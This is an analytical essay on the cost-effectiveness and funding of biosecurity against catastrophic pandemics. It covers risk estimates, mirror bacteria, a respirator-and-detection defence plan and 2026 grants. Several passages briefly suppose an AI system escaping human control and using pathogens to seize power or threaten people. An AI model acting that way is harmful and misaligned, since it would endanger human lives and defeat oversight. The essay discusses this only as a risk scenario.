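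| Risk over the century | Lives saved if the programme removes 1% of the risk | Cost per life | Cost per life if it removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014% chance that everyone dies | 11,200 | $22 million | $2.2 million |
| 1% chance that 10% of people die | 80,000 | $3.1 million | $310,000 |
| 3% chance that 10% of people die | 240,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million. By that standard, a programme that removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost if it prevents the broader class of catastrophes, but not if it prevents only extinction through bioterrorism. Halving the programme's cost or doubling the share of risk it removes would each halve the cost per life saved.

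The American figure is high for a worldwide programme, because people in poorer countries can't pay as much for safety. If the world average were a sixth of the American value, or about $2.4 million, the programme would pass at a 3% risk but fail at 1%. It would also fail if the United States paid the whole bill and counted only its own citizens, about 4% of humanity, because each American life saved would then cost $25 million to $76 million. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that some measures too expensive for one country are worthwhile for a group that shares the cost.

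The comparison with charity is much less favourable. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its recommended programmes, which provide malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamin A and vaccination incentives, save a life for $3,500 to $5,500. Even if the $250 billion removed the entire 1% to 3% risk, each life saved would cost about $10,000 to $31,000.

The illustration understates the benefit by leaving out smaller pandemics and economic losses, and a catastrophe could kill far more than 10% of people. It also assumes that everyone alive today would still be alive when the catastrophe came, which overstates the benefit. Correcting these errors could change the result by a factor of several, but at a 1% reduction in risk the gap with GiveWell is a factor of roughly 200 to 900.

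A donor could close much of that gap by influencing governments. If a $5 million grant led them to spend an extra $1 billion at the rate in the illustration, the spending would save 320 to 960 lives, and each would cost the donor about $5,200 to $15,600. Open Philanthropy was looking for this kind of leverage in 2015. The calculation leaves out whatever else the governments would have done with the $1 billion, and a donor can rarely prove that a grant caused the spending.

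Lewis's own estimate, counting only people alive today, was $1,500 to $26,000 per year of healthy life, which is competitive with health care in rich countries. But he assumed a 1% existential risk over the century, about 70 times the 2017 figure for bioterrorism. He also assumed that $1 billion a year would remove 1% of that risk, while the 2017 programme cost $2.5 billion a year.

### How neglected is it?

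If preventing pandemics is good value for living people, governments already have a reason to pay for it. Lewis, like Shulman and Thornley, explains why governments might still spend too little. People struggle to imagine disasters they have never experienced. A country that prevents a pandemic bears the cost while the whole world benefits. The people whose lives it saves never find out, so politicians get little credit.

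COVID-19 might have changed this, but in interviews for a 2023 guide by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, Tom Inglesby described "COVID fatigue" in government. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, said policymakers were tired of hearing about the pandemic and paying for it.

Lewis reported that the US government planned to spend about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, but the current 80,000 Hours profile gives $17 billion for the same year. Lewis added up two categories of the federal health security budget, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, at about $1.6 billion each. He left out general preparedness programmes, although he thought some of them were relevant. The $17 billion figure uses a much broader definition. For recent data, the profile recommends a tally by the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank. Regan (2023), in *Introducing CSR's new Biodefense Budget Breakdown*,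 says the tally covers total federal biodefence investment.

The profile puts US spending at $27 billion in 2026, up 59% in seven years from a comparable figure of $17 billion, before adjusting for inflation. Lewis's $3 billion is not a comparable baseline. 80,000 Hours presents the increase as a modest response to COVID-19. It is modest relative to the cost of the pandemic, but few people would call a $27 billion budget neglected.

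That total may fall. Leader's Edge (2025), a trade magazine, reported that the second Trump administration had begun to cut or eliminate many biodefence programmes. The main federal institute for infectious disease research spends about a third of its $6.6 billion budget on biodefence and emerging diseases, and Infection Control Today (2026) judged this money to be at risk. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) leads federal preparation for health emergencies. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $3.3 billion, $355 million less than in 2026.

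Federal health agencies estimate that they need $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029 but would receive $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. Agencies have an interest in larger budgets, but their plans fit Lewis's claim about overlap. ASPR (2026) attributes about 65% of the five-year need to emerging infectious diseases and to products that work against several threats.

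Worldwide biosecurity spending is even less certain. 80,000 Hours cites an April 2024 estimate of $130 billion a year, which a contractor for Open Philanthropy produced in about 40 hours. The contractor assumed that biosecurity makes up 1.3% of the roughly $10 trillion spent on health. Governments provide up to $100 billion of the total and foundations about $1 billion. Most of the money goes to vaccine development, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens cause illness. The contractor thought the total could be wrong by a factor of two or three, or about five if the definition of biosecurity is also in doubt.

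Lewis instead tried to count spending according to how much it reduces GCBRs, so a programme with another purpose counts in part if it helps. His estimate, which he called a guess, was $1 billion a year. This fits the claim by Founders Pledge that the worst pandemics receive disproportionately little attention, but someone who thinks ordinary disease surveillance is very useful in a catastrophe would arrive at a much higher figure. Even $1 billion was far more than the tens of millions of dollars a year that Lewis reported for AI safety.

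### Worth funding or a top priority?

Shulman and Thornley believe that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one. The best measures would already pass a cost-benefit test, and each one adopted leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. If safer research halves the first chance, the total risk falls by half a percentage point. If better detection then halves the second, the total falls by only another quarter of a point. The main exception is refuges where a small group could survive and rebuild, which would be harder to justify by cost-benefit analysis because they would save few of the people alive today.

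Lewis thought the two sets of priorities overlapped only partly. He expected existing biosecurity budgets to help against GCBRs without being well aimed at them, so he preferred to redirect those budgets or fund separate work rather than simply add more money. He didn't think experts had overlooked many easy improvements in vaccines or arms control. He thought the main thing effective altruists could add was their concern for the long-term future. If existing work already targeted the worst risks closely, GCBRs would look more like climate change or global health, which are huge but comparatively well-funded problems.

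Overlap with ordinary public health therefore supports the modest claim but weakens the ambitious one. Governments already have reason to do work that overlaps heavily, so a specialist funder adds less there. When the overlap is small, the case for extra work depends more on extinction or permanent collapse, the part people dispute most.

Leaving extinction aside also changes how biosecurity compares with other causes. Nuclear war becomes more important, because Ord gives a full-scale war a 5% chance this century but puts the existential risk from one at only 0.1%. Lewis accepted that, for a longtermist, biosecurity becomes less important relative to AI if humanity would recover from most disasters. 80,000 Hours still considers AI safety the more neglected field, although it thinks progress may be easier in biosecurity, where the science is better established and experts agree more about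 what to do.

Lewis also hesitated to recommend biosecurity to people who are unsure which problem matters most. He suggested that a biologist who cares most about global poverty would usually do better to work on neglected tropical diseases or medical research. That biologist could accept the whole argument about living people and still have good reason to choose another cause.

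## What the two organisations argue and fund in 2025 and 2026

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, works on biorisk because of its worst-case outcomes. In August 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that there was about a 1% to 3% chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival in our lifetimes. He agreed when Robert Wiblin took this to mean a catastrophe in which everyone dies.

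In two posts written after October 2025, he instead wrote that even exotic biological threats were unlikely to kill everyone directly. He thought most of the existential risk came through indirect routes, such as a virus that kills so many people that the survivors can't rebuild industrial civilisation, or an AI system that uses biological weapons to seize power.

His team still uses the 1% to 3% estimate. A colleague repeated it in 2026 as the chance of a pandemic "that threatens human survival", which fits the later posts better than Wiblin's reading does. But the first indirect route assumes that survivors fail to recover, which is less likely given Luisa Rodriguez's research. The second could also count as a risk from AI, so anyone who compares biorisk with AI risk may count it twice.

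### Who would cause it

Snyder-Beattie's best guess is that about 80% of the risk comes from terrorists and other non-state actors (range 65% to 95%), 15% from states (5% to 25%) and 5% from accidents by well-meaning scientists (1% to 10%). He told readers not to take these numbers too literally, since they rest on "vibes and heuristics". The estimates also leave out AI systems acting on their own, which he thinks might pose more risk than all three groups.

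More than 80% of the state share comes from accidental or unauthorised releases from weapons programmes. These releases make up about 12% of the total, so he worries about them more than about civilian accidents. Deliberate use by a state accounts for less than 3%.

The 80% figure for non-state actors is a forecast about technology. Snyder-Beattie accepts that bioterrorism has been very rare and mostly ineffective, but he attributes this to technical limits and thinks many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. Thorstad's doubts about whether anyone wants human extinction matter less here, because a group that wanted only mass death might still cause a collapse. Even so, the past record can't show how many such groups there would be.

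If he is right, the priorities should be screening orders for synthetic DNA, making AI models refuse dangerous requests and improving intelligence on terrorists. Verifying the treaty against biological weapons would matter less. He also thinks the measures against terrorists are easier to achieve.

### Mirror bacteria

In October 2025, Thorstad wrote in a discussion on *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2025) that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology. Snyder-Beattie answered with the example of mirror life.

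The large molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. DNA is right-handed, and the building blocks of proteins are left-handed. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, would use the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. They could also persist in soil and dust, making it as dangerous to go outdoors as it would be without an immune system. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. According to 80,000 Hours, many of the people who had been working towards creating them joined the warning.

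Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a release of mirror bacteria would be catastrophic at more than 10% but probably not more than 80%. He did not expect the bacteria to take over whole ecosystems, because they would have little to feed on and would adapt slowly. Traces of them might still turn up almost everywhere. Some scientists estimate that making a mirror bacterium would cost about $500 million, while Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons.

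Snyder-Beattie thought scientists' near-unanimous opposition had lowered the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria by a factor of two to four, from 1% or 2% to perhaps 0.25%. Those inputs give a range of 0.25% to 1%, so he quoted the lowest result. If 0.25% is right, mirror bacteria make up between a twelfth and a quarter of his 1% to 3% estimate of total risk. They are a serious answer to Thorstad's request for an example, but most of the estimate must come from other threats. Snyder-Beattie says he knows of other worrying examples but won't describe them publicly, so outsiders can't check them.

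### The four pillars

In October 2025 Snyder-Beattie published *The Four Pillars*, a defensive plan built on protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until the medical countermeasures are ready.

Snyder-Beattie now thinks even the broad-spectrum antivirals in the funder's 2018 plans could prove too narrow against a determined attacker, who can choose from a vast number of possible pathogens and adapt them to resist known treatments. The Soviet programme, for example, produced plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics. A list of threats drawn up in advance would probably have missed mirror bacteria. Even a vaccine developed in 100 days would have come too late for the omicron variant of COVID-19 in China, which by his figures infected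 about 80% of people there within six weeks.

But every pathogen that infects people has to get into the body. Snyder-Beattie thinks the lungs are the hardest route to protect, because people can't stop breathing and air is harder to sterilise than food, water or surfaces. Shulman argued in 2020 that physical barriers, sterilisation and genetic sequencing could eventually contain any new disease. Snyder-Beattie used to think this would have to wait for the wealth that advanced AI might create, but he now believes that much of the protection is affordable with existing equipment.

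The plan concentrates on human infection because he attributes more than 95% of the risk to it and less than 5% to attacks on agriculture. He had asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at once and could never grow again. The researcher concluded that the United States could still feed its population for 500 years on bacteria grown with natural gas. The infrastructure would cost about $500 billion to build, and food already in the supply chain would last about 18 months in the meantime. Countries with smaller stocks and less gas would be in much more trouble.

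| Pillar | Goal for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | 30 million respirators for critical workers in the US | Under $500 million |
| Protected buildings | A tested guide that ordinary people can use to protect a building within two weeks | $5 million to $10 million a year |
| Detection | Recognition of any new pathogen a month before it has infected most people | Under $100 million a year |

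Snyder-Beattie set no comparable target for medical countermeasures. Two years of work on the other three areas would cost about $700 million, which fits his overall estimate of under $1 billion.

### Would people wear the respirators?

The plan relies on elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. A good one lets through about 1% of particles. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one, 1% of the exhaled particles escape and 1% of those get through the second mask, so transmission falls about 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks this reduction would stop even measles.

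The calculation assumes that both masks seal properly and filter exhaled air, though masks with an exhalation valve may not filter it. It also assumes that people keep their masks on. Someone who removes theirs for a tenth of their exposure time will inhale about 11% of the particles, which cuts their own protection from a factor of 100 to about 9.

Snyder-Beattie said the mask model he showed Wiblin fits about 90% of faces at the first attempt, although a beard like Wiblin's can break the seal. He conceded that health workers dislike these masks, which look frightening, muffle speech and collect condensation inside. When they spoke, he had not yet worn one for a full working week. He argued that people would put up with all this if infection meant almost certain death, and that COVID-19 was dangerous enough to kill many people but not enough to make everyone take drastic precautions.

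That is plausible for a disease that visibly kills most of the people who catch it. It doesn't apply to an infection that spreads for months before anyone falls ill, unless someone detects the infection before then. It is also little help in an ordinary pandemic, because many people would wear the masks badly or not at all.

### What the respirators would cost

Buying 30 million respirators for under $500 million requires a price below $17 each. Elastomeric respirators typically cost $20 to $80, so the total would be $600 million to $2.4 billion. Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that cheaper silicone, a simpler design and mass production could bring the price down to $10. The masks would then cost $300 million, leaving $200 million for storage and delivery. At current prices, the plan is probably too expensive for a group of donors, but even $2.4 billion is less than a tenth of the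 US government's annual biodefence spending. Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large government order, placed by the Department of Defense.

Worldwide protection would cost much more. According to 80,000 Hours, Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, estimated that a stockpile for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. That averages about $2.5 billion a year, the same as the health programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced in 2017.

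Governments could justify the stockpile without considering extinction. Snyder-Beattie cited an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 has a 50% chance of happening within 25 years, or about 2.7% a year. If each such pandemic costs the world $10 trillion, the expected loss is about $270 billion a year, and the stockpile would pay for itself by preventing 1% of that loss.

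*Cost effective pandemic preparedness* proposes a test for donors who care only about ordinary pandemics: preventing a death should cost no more than about $5,000, which is roughly what GiveWell's recommended charities spend to save a life. It assumes that pandemics kill an average of 5.6 million people every four years. That is 1.4 million a year, although the post gives 1.6 million. To pass the test, spending of $2.5 billion a year would have to prevent 500,000 deaths a year, more than a third of the 1.4 million. Masks for essential workers are unlikely to prevent that many.

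The answer is very different for someone who accepts Snyder-Beattie's risk estimate. Wiblin said the funder's team believed the four pillars could at least halve the worst risks. If the $50 billion stockpile did this alone, which is a generous assumption, halving a 1% to 3% chance that 8 billion people die would save 40 million to 120 million lives in expectation, at about $400 to $1,250 each. With the forecasting tournament's lowest median for extinction, 1 in 50,000, each life saved would cost $625,000.

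### Protecting buildings and detecting outbreaks

Isolation would be enough for most people in a pandemic that spreads only from person to person. But they would need protected buildings if a pathogen such as mirror bacteria filled the air outside, since nobody can eat or sleep in a respirator. Hospitals already keep patients safe in rooms with filtered air, and laboratories raise mice without immune systems in much the same way, but doing this for millions of homes is the difficult part.

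One option is a disinfectant vapour called triethylene glycol, which the gas industry already uses in large amounts. Studies in the 1940s found that glycol vapours could cut airborne germs by a factor of about 10,000, but Snyder-Beattie thinks a factor of 30 is more realistic in an ordinary building, where air flows in and out. Filtering the incoming air could work better. About 60% of US houses have a furnace fan strong enough to push air through a high-grade filter, and people might be able to make such filters from household insulation.

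This mostly works in theory, and Snyder-Beattie said that "someone needs to test it." By 2026 his colleagues had used tape and towels to reduce the hardest-to-filter particles about 30-fold. They want untrained households to be able to maintain a reduction of at least 1,000-fold for a week, and they are unsure how much protection mirror bacteria would require. A reader pointed out that a power cut would stop the fans and end the protection.

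The third pillar relies on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample such as wastewater, without looking for a particular pathogen. If infections double every three days, an outbreak that has reached 0.1% of people needs about ten more doublings to reach everyone. Detecting it at that point would give about 30 days' warning, or about 27 days before half of the population is infected. Real epidemics slow down as fewer people remain to infect, so the warning could be somewhat longer.

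In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of the year the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which the funder supports, would be able to detect an outbreak once about 1% of people were infected. He called this "not very good". Detecting a fast-spreading disease at 0.1% instead would give only ten more days of warning, and Wiblin noted that it would require roughly ten times as much sequencing. Detection is worth far more against a slow, hidden infection. If cases doubled every month, the same improvement would give more than three extra months.

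Snyder-Beattie also acknowledges that the plan might fail if a nuclear war had already destroyed infrastructure, or if an AI system combined disease with cyberattacks and drones. The AI scenario is an awkward weakness because Snyder-Beattie thinks AI takeover is one of the main routes to existential catastrophe. The plan is better suited to the other route, collapse, because protecting essential workers is a direct way to prevent it.

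### The 2026 grants

In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie said that most of the programme's budget went to prevention rather than to the four pillars, though he thought this might change.

The funder invited new proposals in 2026. Coefficient Giving (2026) explained that progress in AI and biotechnology had made the problem more urgent, so it wanted to "spend more and spend faster". It expected to give more than $100 million to biosecurity that year, a total that was not limited to the new proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) set out four core categories:

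- **Transmission suppression** covers respirators, air filters and disinfectant vapours. Past grantees include ProEquip, which is working on a stockpile for critical workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity.
- **Technical safeguards and governance** includes DNA screening and tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.
- **Policy and advocacy** includes the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works with scientists on the risks of mirror life.
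- **Field-building** pays for fellowships, events and other ways of bringing people into the work.

Coefficient Giving warned that it was much less likely to fund detection, ultraviolet light, rapid diagnostic tests, food resilience and medical countermeasures, which were outside the core of its call. The call therefore gave less weight to two of the four pillars. Coefficient Giving did not explain these choices in the call, but Snyder-Beattie's team has said elsewhere that drugs and vaccines take a long time to develop and already attract a great deal of money, and Snyder-Beattie doubted that ultraviolet lamps could be everywhere within two years. The choice on detection is harder to explain, because 80,000 Hours lists it among its three most promising ideas. One possible reason is that the 2026 US federal budget included money for a national detection system.

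Someone concerned only with ordinary pandemics would have drawn up a different list. Rapid tests and vaccines would probably move into the core, while homemade clean rooms and rules on mirror life would drop out. Clean indoor air would still help against influenza every winter, and respirators would still protect hospital staff in any outbreak. DNA screening is also worthwhile for anyone worried about smaller attacks. Detection would be on both lists. For example, the Nucleic Acid Observatory's sequencing found that influenza C, which laboratories rarely test for, was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city.

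The call closed on 11 May 2026, and Coefficient Giving aimed to answer applicants by the end of June. Its closing notice listed no winners. In October the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced Coefficient Giving's pledge to buy more bed nets. Coefficient Giving therefore has a financial stake in AI and biosecurity as well as a grant programme, and it still considers malaria worth large sums.

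### Biosecurity compared with AI

80,000 Hours ranks catastrophic pandemics somewhat below advanced AI, mainly because it thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. It acknowledges that the risk from AI is more speculative, since pandemics have already killed millions. It also thinks progress is easier in biosecurity, which it counts as a reason to work on it.

The two organisations seem to disagree about whether AI safety or biosecurity is more neglected. 80,000 Hours says AI safety is, even after the field's rapid growth since 2023, because it compares AI safety with the whole of biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie's team counts only people who work full-time on existential biological risk. A team member roughly estimated that there were about 160 of them in 2026, compared with more than 200 organisations working on AI safety. The narrower count is fairer for judging the funder's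 own programme, but it leaves out much of the ordinary public health work that would help in a catastrophe.

Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that AI was probably at most ten times as important as biorisk. To illustrate this, he compared a 30% chance of extinction from AI with a 1% to 3% chance from biology. Those figures make extinction from AI 10 to 30 times as likely, so biosecurity would have to be much more neglected or easier to improve to make up the difference.

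80,000 Hours argues that AI also makes biorisk worse. Chatbots could give people expert advice, specialised models could help skilled scientists design more harmful pathogens, and an AI system that had escaped human control could use a pathogen as a threat or a weapon.

The evidence on AI advice is mixed. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, gave the scores from the test on which AI models beat most expert virologists. The experts scored 22% on difficult questions about failed experiments in their own specialities, teams of experts scored about 40%, and an OpenAI model from early 2025 scored about 45%. These results weaken the old argument that AI can't supply the practical knowledge missing from textbooks. But the test was written, and the randomised trial of practical work showed no clear benefit from AI.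 Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2% and expected it to rise.

AI could help defenders too. Snyder-Beattie disagrees with people who conclude that biosecurity work is pointless because a powerful, friendly AI would solve the problem and a hostile one would defeat any defence. He argues that even if defenders have the better AI, attackers may be able to design a pathogen faster than defenders can manufacture millions of masks. He also expects some hostile systems to be only moderately capable. Both points favour building stockpiles early.

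In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate its new work on helping the transition to advanced AI go well. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* traces the organisation's path from global health to pandemics and AI. 80,000 Hours still counts biosecurity among the most pressing problems, and has continued to update its profile of the problem and interview specialists. But biosecurity now competes for attention with AI, the organisation's main priority, and much of the newer argument for working on biosecurity, including most of Moulange's interview, is about what AI might do.
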